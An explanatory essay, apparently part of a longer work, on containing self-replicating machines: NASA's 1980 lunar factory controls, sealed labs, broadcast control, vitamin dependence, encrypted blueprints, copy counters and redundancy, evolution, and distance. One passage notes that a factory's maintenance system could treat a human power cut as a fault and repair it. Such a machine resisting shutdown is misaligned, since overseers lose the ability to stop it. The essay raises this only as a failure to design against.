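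This arrangement gives the part of the machine that reasons best the least access to the machine's basic controls, much as an animal's brain can't edit its genes. The precaution is sensible, but by the team's own argument, no barrier inside a clever machine is guaranteed to hold.

In von Tiesenhausen's design, the original factory also keeps the master plan for the whole field and gives its copies only subordinate programs. A copy that strayed from the field therefore couldn't organise a complete new industry. It could still build more factories, however, and the only remaining check would be the limit in its own program, because it would have left behind the system that counts factories and ends growth.

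Von Tiesenhausen's best answer to the sociobiology argument is to reprogram faulty copies. If one factory begins to neglect its work, Level II can restore that factory's instructions before its descendants take over. But he doesn't explain how Level II would notice the fault. A factory that had inherited a faulty model of itself might compare itself with the model and find nothing wrong. He also doesn't provide for errors in Level II's own program, where a single error could affect every factory in the field. Level III can reprogram Level II when products or plans change, but his list of tasks doesn't mention mutations in Level II.

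He also proposed that a factory dismantle its copying equipment once it has finished copying, and use the parts for production. This could be more dependable, because a factory without that equipment can't copy itself even if its program is faulty. But he also wanted factories to be able to convert part of their production plant back into copying equipment if the owners needed more growth, so the same program errors could matter again.

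The plan also conflicts with the off switch. The Level I controls are mainly meant to keep the factory fully functional in all foreseeable circumstances, and this goal normally overrides everything else. The factory also has back-up energy sources. If people on Earth cut the main power, a good maintenance system would treat the cut as a fault and try to repair it. Designers would have to add an instruction not to repair that fault, then protect the instruction from copying errors. Von Tiesenhausen's lists include a command to end growth but none to shut a factory down.

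He called his report a very first approach. Among other questions, he left open how much people should intervene, at what points and in what form, which is most of the problem of keeping the machines under human control. The power switch was the only one of the 1980 controls that engineers already knew roughly how to build, and the team never worked out how reliable any of the controls would have to be.

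Later proposals rely less on managing an existing population. To prevent uncontrolled copying on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben's *To evolve or not to evolve* first proposes manufacturing machines centrally and denying them the ability to copy themselves. Freitas, who had been on the NASA team, also came to build safety into the machine's design. He and Merkle wanted to ban all replicators except "inherently safe" ones, by which they meant replicators that can't evolve and don't compete with living things for resources.

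## Can a replicator be built so that it cannot survive outside its laboratory?

The obvious way to contain a replicator is to build it inside something it can't get out of. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described a sealed laboratory for experiments with assemblers, his proposed machines for building things molecule by molecule. The laboratory is about the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. One end holds a ball with many layers, and the workspace at its centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers.

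The ball is almost entirely barriers. A skin of sensors covers a thick diamond shell. The diamond encloses a layer of heat insulation, then a peppercorn-sized shell of metal and oxidizer that serves as a demolition charge. A smaller shell and a second layer of sensors surround the workspace. If anything breaks through either set of sensors, from outside or inside, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and makes the contents almost as hot as the surface of the Sun. No solid survives that heat, and the diamond shell contains the blast. Wires carry power and signals through the layers, so people can direct an experiment and see the results, but only information leaves the ball.

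A sealed laboratory would protect well against accidents and burglars, but the plans for a dangerous replicator are information and could leave through the laboratory's data plug. Drexler imagined hobbyists exchanging designs that they had tried out in these laboratories. Such a file is harmless as long as every assembler that could follow it is also sealed in, but a single unsealed assembler could build the replicator from it. Also, only assemblers could build such a laboratory, so somebody would have to use assemblers behind cruder walls to make the first one.

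The 10-tonne rover that Ellery and Muscatello designed for Mars would need a large building as its laboratory. Melting a rover that got loose inside would take as much energy as three tonnes of TNT releases, so it would be easier to limit the rover's supplies. If it needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, as the NASA team's 18-element design did, it would have to process 450 tonnes of soil for each copy, or about twenty truckloads. In a hall with a solid floor, people could stop the copying by delivering no more soil. This would fail if the rover got outside, where soil is plentiful. Most later proposals therefore try to design the machine so that it lacks something essential wherever it goes.

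### Safe by design

Freitas and Merkle would allow "inherently safe" replicators, which can neither evolve nor compete with living things. A microscopic machine that eats leaves would not qualify even if it copied itself perfectly, because it would still compete with living things.

But the definition doesn't require the machine to stop copying itself. Mars has no known life to compete with, so a factory that copied itself perfectly until it covered the planet could meet both conditions. In practice, Freitas and Merkle rely mainly on broadcast control and vitamin dependence, which would also keep a stray machine from copying itself.

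### Instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine, NASA's lunar factory and Drexler's original assembler all carry their own building instructions. A machine under broadcast control has no plans and no computer. It receives one simple command at a time from outside, and the commands direct it to build a second machine like itself. Both machines then follow the same signals and build two more. The operator can switch them all from copying to making something useful by sending different commands. Freitas and Merkle quote Merkle's name for such machines, "gutless wonders", which can barely interpret an instruction to move an arm one nanometre to the left.

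Freitas and Merkle designed an assembler that gets both its power and its instructions from pressure pulses. It floats in a fluid, and a sound generator sends the pulses through the fluid at 10 megahertz. Each pulse moves a piston in every assembler. A swing between 2 and 3 atmospheres steps the mechanism forward to the next control and turns it, a swing between 1 and 2 steps it back without turning anything, and a full swing from 1 to 3 turns the same control again. These three strokes let the operator work every joint in the assembler's arms. An assembler spilled on the floor would be out of reach of the pulses, so it would have neither power nor instructions. Each new assembler also starts with its piston locked, and it can't respond until the operator slowly raises the pressure to 4 atmospheres.

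Nobody has built this assembler. *Mechanosynthesis: From Theory to Experiment*, which reviews recent work at the company CBN Nano Technologies, describes some of the operations it would need. The company's researchers used tools fixed to a surface to remove selected hydrogen and silicon atoms and to form bonds between carbon atoms. This is progress towards building with molecules, but nobody has yet combined such operations into a machine that copies itself.

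Broadcast control works best against accidents. It also reduces the danger from mutation, because the machines carry no blueprint that could mutate, although an error in the central computer would reach every machine at once. A thief who took only the machines could do little with them without the sequence of commands, but a pressure sensor in the tank could record the commands unless the operator disguised them. The design does not restrain the operator, who could signal a machine to build another with its own computer and plans, which would no longer need the signals.

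An online essay, *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, suggests a halfway version. Each machine keeps its instructions once it has them but can't pass them on, so every new machine must download a copy from a larger master machine. The master can't copy its own instructions either, and gets them from a still larger one. Any offspring of a stray machine would therefore be unable to reproduce. One reader objected that the masters themselves could mutate or escape. The author replied that the masters would be fewer and bigger, and so might be easier to control or destroy. That seems fair, but the masters would still need some other form of containment.

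### Ingredients the machine can't find

A machine with vitamin dependence can keep working without a certain ingredient, but it needs that ingredient to copy itself. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed gets carbon and hydrogen from acetylene gas. The tips of its tools also contain silicon and tin, and making a new set takes 30 atoms of each. About a dozen specially made molecules, present in the fluid at a few parts per billion, supply these atoms. If the operator leaves these molecules out, the assembler can still make products that contain only carbon and hydrogen, but it can't reproduce.

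A replicator that needs an ingredient supplied only in its laboratory stops copying itself after an escape even if nobody notices, whereas an off switch requires someone to use it. Biologists already make engineered bacteria dependent on such an ingredient.

Silicon is one of the most common elements on Earth, so the protection comes from the assembler being able to take it in only as part of one particular molecule. A machine that could digest sand would get round this limit, and one that could take in a similar molecule might too. Theft is also easy, because a microgram of silicon and tin in the right proportions would be enough for more than 100 trillion assemblers. A vitamin is easier to guard if each copy needs a lot of it, but then it is more expensive to ship.

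The RepRap printer depends on "vitamins", which RepRap's *Vitamin* page describes as parts that the printer can't make "at least for now". Its designers used them because they couldn't avoid them, and the project treats each one as a shortcoming to remove. Shops sell all of them. Needing a vitamin keeps a replicator contained only while the replicator's owners want to keep that dependence and nobody else will supply the vitamin.

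Designers can make a replicator depend on outside sources for both its ingredients and its instructions. In a scheme called exponential assembly, microscopic robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until the surfaces are full. A separate factory supplies the parts, and the power and commands come from outside. Freitas and Merkle consider this scheme very safe, and it's hard to see how such an arm could copy itself anywhere else.

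The same reasoning applies to making the machine depend on a single artificial fuel. Without that fuel it stops altogether, so a stray machine can't wander about causing damage either. Designers can restrict the raw material too. Freitas and Merkle suggest acetylene or butane, which would also keep the machine from competing with living things for carbon. But both occur naturally, butane in natural gas and acetylene in the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan. An escaped machine that used butane might find all the carbon it needed at a gas terminal, although it would still need power and instructions.

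### Blueprints that an error destroys

Even if a machine can't copy itself outside the laboratory, an error in copying its blueprint might remove that restriction from its descendants. The Foresight Institute's safety guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped write, therefore recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error randomizes it.

The machine has to decrypt the blueprint before it can follow it. With a suitable cipher, one wrong digit turns the whole result into nonsense, so the machine can't build a slightly different offspring. But with a stream cipher, a common type, one wrong bit in the encrypted blueprint produces just one wrong bit in the decrypted one, so a mutation would survive decryption.

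A simpler safeguard is a checksum, a number calculated from the whole blueprint. The machine repeats the calculation before copying itself and halts if the result differs. But a fault could disable the check and leave the copying equipment working. Encryption is harder to bypass, because a machine that skipped decryption would have no readable instructions.

Neither method catches errors outside the blueprint. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, imagines a robot arm that leaves out one carbon atom when it builds another arm, which causes the new arm to leave out the same atom. The defect passes from parent to offspring even though the blueprint remains correct, much as misfolded proteins called prions spread. Yudkowsky thinks such defects would hardly ever give a machine an advantage. Saving an atom might cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999,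 far too little for natural selection to act on.

This is a good argument against gradual improvement over many generations. But one reader replied that copying could run out of control without any improvement if a single error can remove the circuit that shuts it off.

Encryption also gives some protection against theft. A stolen blueprint is useless without the key, but a machine that reads its own blueprint must contain the key, which a skilled enough thief could find. Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought encryption was the most interesting idea in the guidelines because it might prevent hijacking. He wondered whether cells had evolved something similar to stop viruses from taking over their machinery.

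The guidelines also suggest programming termination dates into machines. The date has to be the same for all of them. If each machine stopped working a year after it was built but copied itself every month, it could make about a dozen copies, and the population would keep growing. A shared calendar date stops every machine at once, provided that each copy inherits the date and a working clock.

A built-in shutdown date is much more useful against slow replicators than fast ones. If one of NASA's lunar factories escaped with a shutdown date five years ahead, doubling every year would produce at most 32 factories before they all stopped. Drexler's replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so even a date one day ahead would allow 86 doublings, or about 1.5 million tonnes of machines.

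Freitas and Merkle argue that designers can include dozens of safeguards and make the chance of a malfunction as small as they like. If three safeguards each fail once in a thousand escapes, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion escapes. That independence is doubtful, because a dishonest operator could disable all three at once, and a company in a hurry might leave them out. Freitas and Merkle also accept that a safe version of a technology doesn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous one.

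### Which machines are dangerous?

A replicator with all these restrictions can still copy itself, so the ability to copy is a poor guide to how dangerous a machine is. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* makes this argument with two imaginary desktop factories. One takes in canisters of acetylene, builds tiny blocks from the gas and assembles them into products. The other takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks and only assembles them. Both can make the same range of products.

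The block assembler does perhaps a tenth of what the acetylene factory does, but it would be fairly easy to design one that could assemble a copy of itself. The acetylene factory would need about a hundred times as much machinery as it has to copy itself. Yet a hostile government trying to develop the technology would learn far more from the acetylene factory, which can also make block assemblers. Neither machine can make an acetylene factory. The essay concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of either accidents or abuse.

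That claim goes too far for accidents, since a machine that can't make copies can't multiply out of control. But the example does show that the ability to copy itself isn't enough to make a machine dangerous. The block assembler would stop when its cassettes ran out, because it couldn't find more outside the laboratory. A replicator's danger depends on how much it needs from people, which is what Zuse meant by a machine's frame. A regulator would learn more from a list of what a machine needs from outside than from whether it can copy itself.

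In a 2004 paper, Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories can multiply rapidly without being able to operate independently. One factory can make the equipment for a second, and the two can then equip two more, so output can keep doubling. Freitas and Merkle quote them as saying that such factories "need have no ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation".

Phoenix and Treder had already argued in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003) for a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control, which they said would pose "no inherent danger". This is a reasonable claim about runaway copying, but whether such a factory would make dangerous products depends on who controls it.

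### A seed that has to live off the land

A manufacturer on Earth loses little by building machines that depend on power lines and chemical suppliers, because both already exist. Mars has neither, and people want to send a replicator there because it could work without them.

A design study that NASA funded in 2003 and 2004 illustrates the conflict. According to the Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel and his colleagues designed a self-replicating system, made of small standard units, that would be less complex than a Pentium 4 chip. The design followed the Foresight Institute's safety recommendations. The team wrote that a machine able to copy itself from raw materials without help would be extremely difficult to build and "possibly not desirable". Yet one of their main reasons for pursuing the subject was a very similar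 machine, a lunar factory that would run on sunlight and local materials.

Some safeguards would hinder a Mars mission much more than others. Encrypting the blueprint would add almost no difficulty, since it works as well on Mars as in a tank of fluid. Requiring a special fuel would mean shipping it from Earth. Sunlight makes the mission practical, but nobody can withhold it from an escaped replicator. Broadcast control gets slower with distance. The 1980 NASA study suggested that workers on Earth could direct a lunar factory, with its computer only relaying their commands. A signal takes 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a copy that needed a million steps, each checked from Earth, would spend about a month waiting for signals. The average round trip to Mars is about 25 minutes, so the same copy would take nearly fifty years.

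A computer on Mars could send the commands instead. A rover that strayed out of radio range would then stop, which is a useful safeguard. But if no people had arrived yet, the computer and the rovers together would be an independent replicator, and nothing would contain the system as a whole.

Engineers might also keep a seed dependent while it was on Earth and remove the restriction just before launch or after landing. But nobody would want to trust astronauts' lives to a machine that had never shown it could copy itself without help, and testing that ability would create the machine that the restriction was supposed to prevent.

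Ellery and Eiben face the same conflict on the Moon. In their plan each machine makes two copies, and thirteen generations produce about 2 million machines. They suggested a central factory but rejected it as impractical, because it would remove most of the attraction of self-replication. They preferred to let the machines copy themselves but withhold some essential materials from them.

### Working out a compromise

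Suppose that a seed makes everything except one small ingredient. It weighs 10 tonnes and copies itself in a year, and 10 kilograms of each copy, a thousandth of its mass, must come from Earth. The largest number of machines that can exist at once is

N = N0 + S/v

where N0 is the number that landed, S is the total amount of the ingredient delivered and v is the amount in each machine. One seed and one tonne of the ingredient give a maximum of 101 machines. The population doubles every year until the ingredient runs out in the seventh. The owners have then shipped 11 tonnes and received about 1,000 tonnes of machinery, so they keep most of the benefit of a replicator.

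The same formula applies to a runaway machine. Even if it ignored every command, it could make only as many copies as it had ingredient for, which would be one if people handed out 10 kilograms at a time. It could dismantle other machines for their ingredient, but each new machine would use up an old one, so the total wouldn't rise. This limit holds however clever the machine is, provided that it can't find a substitute and that the amount needed per copy, v, stays the same. If an altered machine could manage with 1 kilogram, the same tonne would make 1,000 copies instead of 100. Designers should therefore choose an ingredient that a machine can't work with less of.

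The withheld material also has to be unavailable both at the landing site and around the laboratory. One of the materials that Ellery and Eiben would withhold is ordinary salt, which is scarce on the Moon. They acknowledge that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. It also wouldn't contain a replicator that escaped on Earth, where salt is plentiful in the sea.

It would be better to make the replicator depend on a manufactured part, and a microchip is the obvious choice. If the chip held the key to the replicator's encrypted blueprint, it would be difficult to replace with one from a discarded phone. Ellery and Muscatello's machine would lack this safeguard because it uses vacuum tubes instead of chips.

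People who depend on the machines will want a reserve of the ingredient. If 10 of the 100 or so machines wear out each year, and nobody can recover the ingredient from them, replacing them takes 100 kilograms a year. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about every 26 months, so a settlement would need to store about 430 kilograms to survive one missed delivery. If a faulty machine got into the store, it and its descendants could make 43 unwanted machines. People could probably deal with 43 large machines, but doubling the reserve would double the number that could be made. Ellery and Eiben also warn that supply centres become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows.

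Under this arrangement, whoever controlled the shipments from Earth could shut down the settlement's industry. The settlers would have a strong reason to learn to make the ingredient themselves, and a thousand tonnes of machinery to help them.

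## Can a limit on copying survive errors and evolution?

Withholding an ingredient stops a replicator only while somebody controls the deliveries. A copy counter, which limits how many times a machine can be copied, needs no deliveries, so it could work as well on Mars as in a laboratory. The 1980 NASA team proposed one without saying how to build it. Ellery (2022) designed one in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, based on the way human cells limit their divisions. Cells sometimes escape their limit and become cancerous, and he found that his counter could fail in a similar way.

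### How cells limit their divisions

Human chromosomes end in telomeres, caps in which one short DNA sequence, TTAGGG, repeats about two thousand times. The enzyme that copies DNA can't copy the end of a strand, so the caps lose 50 to 200 letters each time the cell divides. They start at 10,000 to 15,000 letters, and the cell stops dividing for good when they shrink to 4,000 to 6,000. This allows about 40 to 60 divisions, which biologists call the Hayflick limit. Bacteria can divide indefinitely because their DNA is circular and has no ends to lose.

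The loss is part of the copying, which makes it useful to an engineer. A cell normally can't divide without shortening the caps on its chromosomes, so it doesn't need a separate mechanism to count divisions.

But some cells have to escape the limit, or the species would die out. The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm rebuild their telomeres with an enzyme called telomerase. Most other cells carry the gene for it but keep it switched off. According to Ellery, telomerase is active in 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours, and most of the others lengthen their telomeres by copying them from one chromosome to another. A tumour cell already has the means to reset the counter, so it doesn't need to evolve a way round it.

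A cell usually has to get past several other barriers before it becomes cancerous. For example, the protein p53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it destroy itself, and up to half of human cancers have a mutation in the gene for p53. Even with these barriers, cancer causes around 30 per cent of deaths in developed countries. But large, long-lived species don't get more cancer than small ones, although they have far more cells. Species with more cells have evidently evolved stronger barriers.

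### A tail of memory cells

Ellery would store a machine's instructions in magnetic core memory, which computers used from the 1950s to the 1970s. Each bit is a small ring, magnetized in one direction for 1 and the other for 0. A lunar factory could make the rings from local materials, and radiation seldom changes them. He would attach a tail of blank memory cells, one for each generation that the owners want. A round of copying goes like this:

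1. The machine physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring for the round, normally two.
3. The machine assembles a blank memory for an offspring, with a tail as short as its own has now become.
4. It copies its instructions into the blank memory, then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other offspring.

He prefers removing a cell to lowering a number in software because the physical change is more robust. The parent's tail has to shrink too. A biological cell divides into two daughters with shortened telomeres, but a machine still exists after it makes a copy, and it could go on making copies forever if only its offspring's tails were shortened.

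If each machine builds two offspring per round, the population triples, so a tail of 13 cells allows 3^13 machines, or about 1.6 million. If each builds one, the population doubles, and 20 cells allow about a million. Ellery considers the tail reliable if each machine builds only one offspring per round. With two, the machine also needs the second counter. If that counter sticks, the machine never returns to step 1 and keeps building offspring without shortening its tail further, which Ellery compares to the uncontrolled growth of a tumour.

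The tail would then still limit the number of generations, but not the number of machines. Suppose the offspring inherit the fault and each machine builds one copy at a time. After 30 copying times, a seed with a 13-cell tail would have about 314 million descendants, and the number would still be rising.

The second counter hardly seems worth this risk. A machine that builds one copy at a time takes as long to make two offspring in one round as it does to go through two rounds with one offspring each. The single round triples the population, while the two rounds quadruple it. Making two offspring per round would save time only if the machine could build both at once.

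Ellery proposes adding more layers of protection. The last is a computer virus in the machine's memory, which activates if the machine starts on a third offspring in the same round. Neural networks control the machine, and the virus overwrites the stored strengths of their connections. Ellery would replace them with the settings of a network that is good only at outputting its own settings, which he likens to giving the machine brain cancer. He prefers this to setting the strengths to zero, which would cut the connections, because metal can grow fine whiskers that might bridge the gaps.

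The virus would help only if the part that detects the third offspring still worked after the second counter failed. Ellery suggests a physical trigger, which could be separate from the counter, but he doesn't design one. The owners would lose only one machine to a false alarm.

A more basic weakness is that the tail is made of memory cells, which a replicator must be able to make for its offspring's memory. Faulty instructions could therefore make it build a longer tail. This ability to make memory cells is the machine's equivalent of telomerase. The tail would be safer if it consisted of parts that the machine couldn't make, but those parts would have to be delivered, as in vitamin dependence, and the counter was meant to avoid deliveries.

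### A million chances to fail

A counter has to be extraordinarily reliable because it has so many chances to fail. Growth from one machine to 2^20 takes 1,048,575 copyings, since each adds one machine. Suppose that each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling the counter in the new machine and all its descendants. The chance of at least one runaway line is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,048,575 ≈ 0.65

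or about 65 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the chance of failure in each copying would have to be about one in 100 million.

Half of all copies are made in the last generation, so a counter failure is likely to come late and affect only one machine at first. While the other machines are still copying, a line without a working counter grows no faster than they do, and a census wouldn't reveal it. After they stop, it is the only line still growing. If a copy takes a year, the line needs another 20 years to reach a million machines, which should be ample time to find a 100-tonne factory. Drexler's microscopic replicator, which copies itself in 1,000 seconds, would need less than six hours.

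Spacecraft often carry three or more versions of a critical system and follow the majority. Ellery and Eiben suggest protecting a copy limit this way. With three counters, copying stops when two of them reach zero, so it runs away only if at least two fail. If each counter fails independently once in a million copyings, the chance that two fail in the same copying is about 3 × (0.000001)^2, or three in a trillion. Over the whole growth to 2^20 machines, the risk falls from 65 per cent with one counter to about 3 in a million with three.

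That figure assumes that each machine repairs a single faulty counter before it copies itself again. If the offspring inherit the fault instead, a second fault can occur generations later, and the risk rises to about 6 in 100,000, which is still far lower than with one counter.

The improvement depends on the counters failing independently. Suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, such as an error in the description they share or a worn robot arm that assembles them all. The risk of a runaway is then about 1 per cent, more than 3,000 times as high as with independent failures, and adding a fourth and a fifth counter of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The circuit that takes the vote is also a shared part. If the machine has only one such circuit and it fails once in a million copyings, the risk is back to 65 per cent.

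In cancer, one fault can weaken several barriers. A cell that loses certain genes for repairing DNA can mutate a hundred to a thousand times as fast, so every other barrier becomes more likely to fail. If a fault in a replicator made each counter fail a hundred times as often, two counters would fail together ten thousand times as often.

Majority voting may also be the wrong rule for replicators. It suits a spacecraft, where shutting down a working system can be as disastrous as trusting a broken one, but a replicator that stops copying too early is only one sterile machine. Designers could therefore let any one of the three counters stop the copying, so that runaway copying would require all three to fail. They could also make the counters as different as possible, for instance a physical tail, a number in software and a calendar date, so that fewer faults could affect them all.

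### Ellery and Eiben's layers

Ellery and Eiben compare their approach to the layers of air defence around a warship. They propose five measures for a replicator on the Moon and reject another, central manufacture.

Two of these work by withholding materials. One of the materials is salt, which the owners would ship from Earth. Little of it would end up in finished parts, but the factory would need it to make acids and other chemicals. Without salt it couldn't make clear glass, silicone plastics and oils, or one of the main types of magnet for its motors. However, the chemical plant is designed to recycle its ingredients, so a factory that wasted little salt could make more copies from a delivery than its owners expected. This makes withholding salt a looser limit than withholding a part that stays inside each machine.

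The other supply is tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which Ellery and Eiben together call "tunicose". These would come from asteroid material on the Moon, and the owners would keep the stock at one site near the south pole. A machine cut off from it couldn't make tool steel, ferrite magnets or the cathodes of its vacuum tubes. Because the stock would be on the Moon, the owners could cut off the supply without waiting for a shipment to run out, but a stray machine might find its own metallic meteorite.

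The next measure is to prevent the machines from learning. People would train the neural networks in advance, and the machines would print them as circuits with fixed connections. The researchers have built a circuit of two artificial neurons that steers a small robot around obstacles. However, they acknowledge that printed circuits vary slightly, so each needs some adjustment after printing, and equipment that can adjust the connections might also allow the machines to learn.

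The machines would also be able to receive signals but not send them to each other, so they couldn't pool their computing power. They also couldn't swap pieces of program, a benefit that Freitas and Merkle consider important. Bacteria evolve quickly partly because they swap DNA, and Merkle recommended in 1989 that designers leave sex out of artificial replicators. But if the machines can't transmit at all, one with a broken counter can't report it.

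The last measure is to protect the instructions with error-correcting codes. These add bits from which a machine can work out what a damaged bit used to be. The simplest method stores everything three times and takes the majority value for each bit. The Hamming code needs less memory, as it adds only three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. If one of the seven bits changes, some of the checks no longer match the data. Each position makes a different set of checks fail, so the machine can tell which bit to change back. This doesn't work if two of the seven bits change, so spacecraft use stronger codes, encoding the data with one and then encoding the result with another.

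Human cells make about one error in 100 million letters when they copy their DNA. Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve one error in a billion bits, and they would like one in 10^15 for a replicator. Whether that is good enough depends on the length of the instructions, which was 272 billion bits for the NASA team's seed. At one error in a billion, every copy would contain about 270 mistakes. At one in 10^15, only one copy in 3,700 would contain any, but growth to 2^20 machines would still produce about 285 altered sets of instructions.

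Very few of those errors would affect the counter, because its instructions take up only a small part of the description. If they took up 10,000 bits, the chance of an error altering them at any point in the million copyings would be about one in 100,000. Codes can protect the counter's instructions very well, but a machine can still build a faulty counter from a perfect description.

The counter and the codes also depend on each other, as Ellery and Eiben acknowledge. The codes keep the counter's instructions intact, and the counter limits copying enough for the codes to correct the errors. Ellery and Eiben are also sceptical of letting the machines evolve within set bounds. They argue that "partial control is no control" and is more dangerous because it gives an illusion of safety.

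### Would the machines evolve at all?

A broken counter gives a machine no new abilities, but evolution might, and over many generations a population could get past one safeguard after another. Drexler doubts that machines of the kind engineers design could evolve this way. In his summary, which Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces, anything that evolves must regularly tolerate small, uncoordinated changes to its structure and still work and compete after each one. Organisms can do this because they descend from a long line of ancestors that did. Designed machines don't have to, since an engineer can change many parts at once and the intermediate versions only have to make sense on paper.

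For example, if a mutation widened one pipe in a factory, the pipe would no longer fit its valves, joints and supports. The wider pipe would be useless unless all of these changed in the same generation. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that building a replicator from nanomachinery "does not entail building a system capable of evolution".

A short reply, the Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, points out that mutations happen in the instructions, not in the pipes. If the instructions state the pipe size once and every other dimension is calculated from it, changing that number can produce wider pipes with valves and joints that fit them. The more compressed the instructions, the more often a single error produces a coordinated redesign.

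Freitas and Merkle therefore suggest giving a replicator a blueprint, which lists the parts and how they fit together, instead of a recipe of building steps, because a small change to a recipe can have large effects. This is sensible, but blueprints are long. The safest memory that Ellery considers is core rope, which stores the program as a pattern of wires running through or around magnetic rings. It holds about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. At that density, the NASA seed's description would take up 109,000 cubic metres, more than forty Olympic swimming pools, and Ellery and Eiben suggest keeping five copies. Engineers would have to compress the instructions a great deal, which might make the machine better at evolving.

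Freitas and Gilbreath, however, quote a 1974 claim by Wesley that machines evolve under the same laws as living things and tend towards the highest possible rate of reproduction. His evidence is weak because people chose which of the machines in his argument to build. The NASA team's example of a factory that copies itself at the expense of its products is better because this could happen without anyone choosing it.

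Taylor and Dorin agree that selection would keep whichever machines were best at surviving and reproducing, but they are writing about machines that can evolve. In *The Next Evolution* they judge large machines of that kind the least likely replicators to appear soon. They also explain that somebody might want one because designers can't foresee every condition on another planet, and experience with robots suggests that letting a machine adapt is easier than planning for everything. An owner who chose evolution for this reason would be removing the safeguards on purpose.

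The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different changes in mind. One reader of Futurismic's article objected that people call an organism a success if it survives and reproduces, but expect a machine to do its whole job perfectly. Only survival and reproduction matter for selection. A factory that can no longer make anything for its owners is broken to them, but it may copy itself faster than before. Drexler's argument makes it improbable that random errors would give a mining robot a new way to digest ore, but not that they would disable a counter, which requires only that something break. Once all the other machines have stopped, a machine without a counter is the only one still reproducing, even if it does so clumsily.

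Designers can use this fragility by making the copying equipment depend on the counter. If the equipment can't start until it has removed a cell from the tail, a machine with a broken tail can't copy itself. Freitas and Merkle want the whole design to work like this, so that small changes reliably produce machines that can't copy themselves. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, which indicate that a program can copy itself but be unable to evolve if every possible mutation stops it from copying. Engineers could plausibly test every one-bit change to 10,000 bits of counter instructions, but not every one-bit change to the other 272 billion bits, or every pair of changes.

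### Would errors end a runaway line?

If most errors are harmful, a line of machines that escaped its counter might die out as errors accumulate. Axel Kowald, who works on the biology of ageing, uses this idea to explain why nobody has found alien probes in the solar system. In cells, ribosomes build proteins and are themselves partly made of proteins that other ribosomes built. If they make too many mistakes, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate stabilises instead, as it normally does in living cells.

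Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that machines which cut, weld and measure imperfectly face the same problem even if not one bit of their instructions changes. He illustrates it with a deliberately simple model. After n generations a probe works at a level

S = q^n

where q is the share of its function that each copy keeps. The time to make a copy is k / (S − 0.1), where k sets the overall speed, so copying slows as S falls and stops when S reaches a tenth. With q at 0.95 this happens after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart, the probes take 29,000 years to spread over the first 100 light years and another 114,000 over the next 100. They never get beyond 225.

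Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid this, but he thinks they would have no reason to. Higher accuracy requires more inspection, more rejected parts and more equipment to copy, all of which slow the probe down. Its builders would care mostly about results within their own lifetimes, so they would choose a faster probe that eventually fails. This argument applies at least as well to the owners of a lunar factory, who might need only 20 generations.

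However, the model assumes that quality always falls. No copy turns out slightly better than its siblings, so selection has no variation to act on. In reality, the more accurate machines would leave more descendants, and workshops can improve on their own tools. For example, a toolmaker can grind three metal plates against each other in turn to make them flatter than any of them was at the start.

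Even if Kowald's figures were right, the decline would come far too late to protect a planet. The NASA team's factories would fill the Moon after 32 doublings. Because older machines go on copying too, the average machine would then be only 16 generations from the seed and would still work at 44 per cent of the original level. To end copying after 20 generations, each copy would have to work about 11 per cent less well than the machine that made it. Owners would be unlikely to accept that as a safety measure, because by the tenth generation the machines would work at less than a third of their original level.

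The same wear could also break the counter long before it stopped the copying. If that happened in the tenth generation of Kowald's example, the machines could keep copying themselves for about 35 more generations. Copying would be very slow by the end, but 35 doublings would turn one machine into 34 billion, more than ten times the number of factories that would fit on the Moon.

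## Would sending the machines into space contain them?

If machines on the Moon kept replicating past the limit set by their copy counter, they would still be 384,000 kilometres from Earth. Dyson relied on this distance when he recommended the Moon, Mars and the asteroids for replicators, and Ellery suggests experimenting on the Moon for the same reason. Distance protects the Earth from machines that can't travel through space, but it also keeps people away from the machines, so safety depends increasingly on the safeguards their designers built in.

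### From the Moon to the asteroids

A signal takes time to reach a distant machine, and a repair or demolition crew takes far longer. These delays matter because of how much the machines can multiply in the meantime. The table assumes a runaway population that doubles every year, crews that use ordinary fuel-saving routes within the solar system, and a starship that travels at a tenth of the speed of light.

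| Place | Signal there and back | Time for a crew to arrive | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | Days, if a rocket is ready | Almost none |
| Mars | 25 minutes on average | Up to 3 years, including the wait for a launch opportunity | Up to eightfold |
| Main asteroid belt | Half an hour to an hour | Up to 2.5 years | Up to sixfold |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 42 years | 4 trillion-fold, if there were room |

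Nearly every control still works on the Moon. People can withhold parts, send a stop signal, watch the result almost live and follow up with a demolition crew. The most dangerous stage of testing could also happen there. Engineers would test the digging, refining and assembly equipment separately on Earth, and wait until it had landed on the Moon to combine it into a complete machine that works from soil. But every failed test would require another flight, and success on the dry, airless Moon wouldn't prove that the machine would work on Mars.

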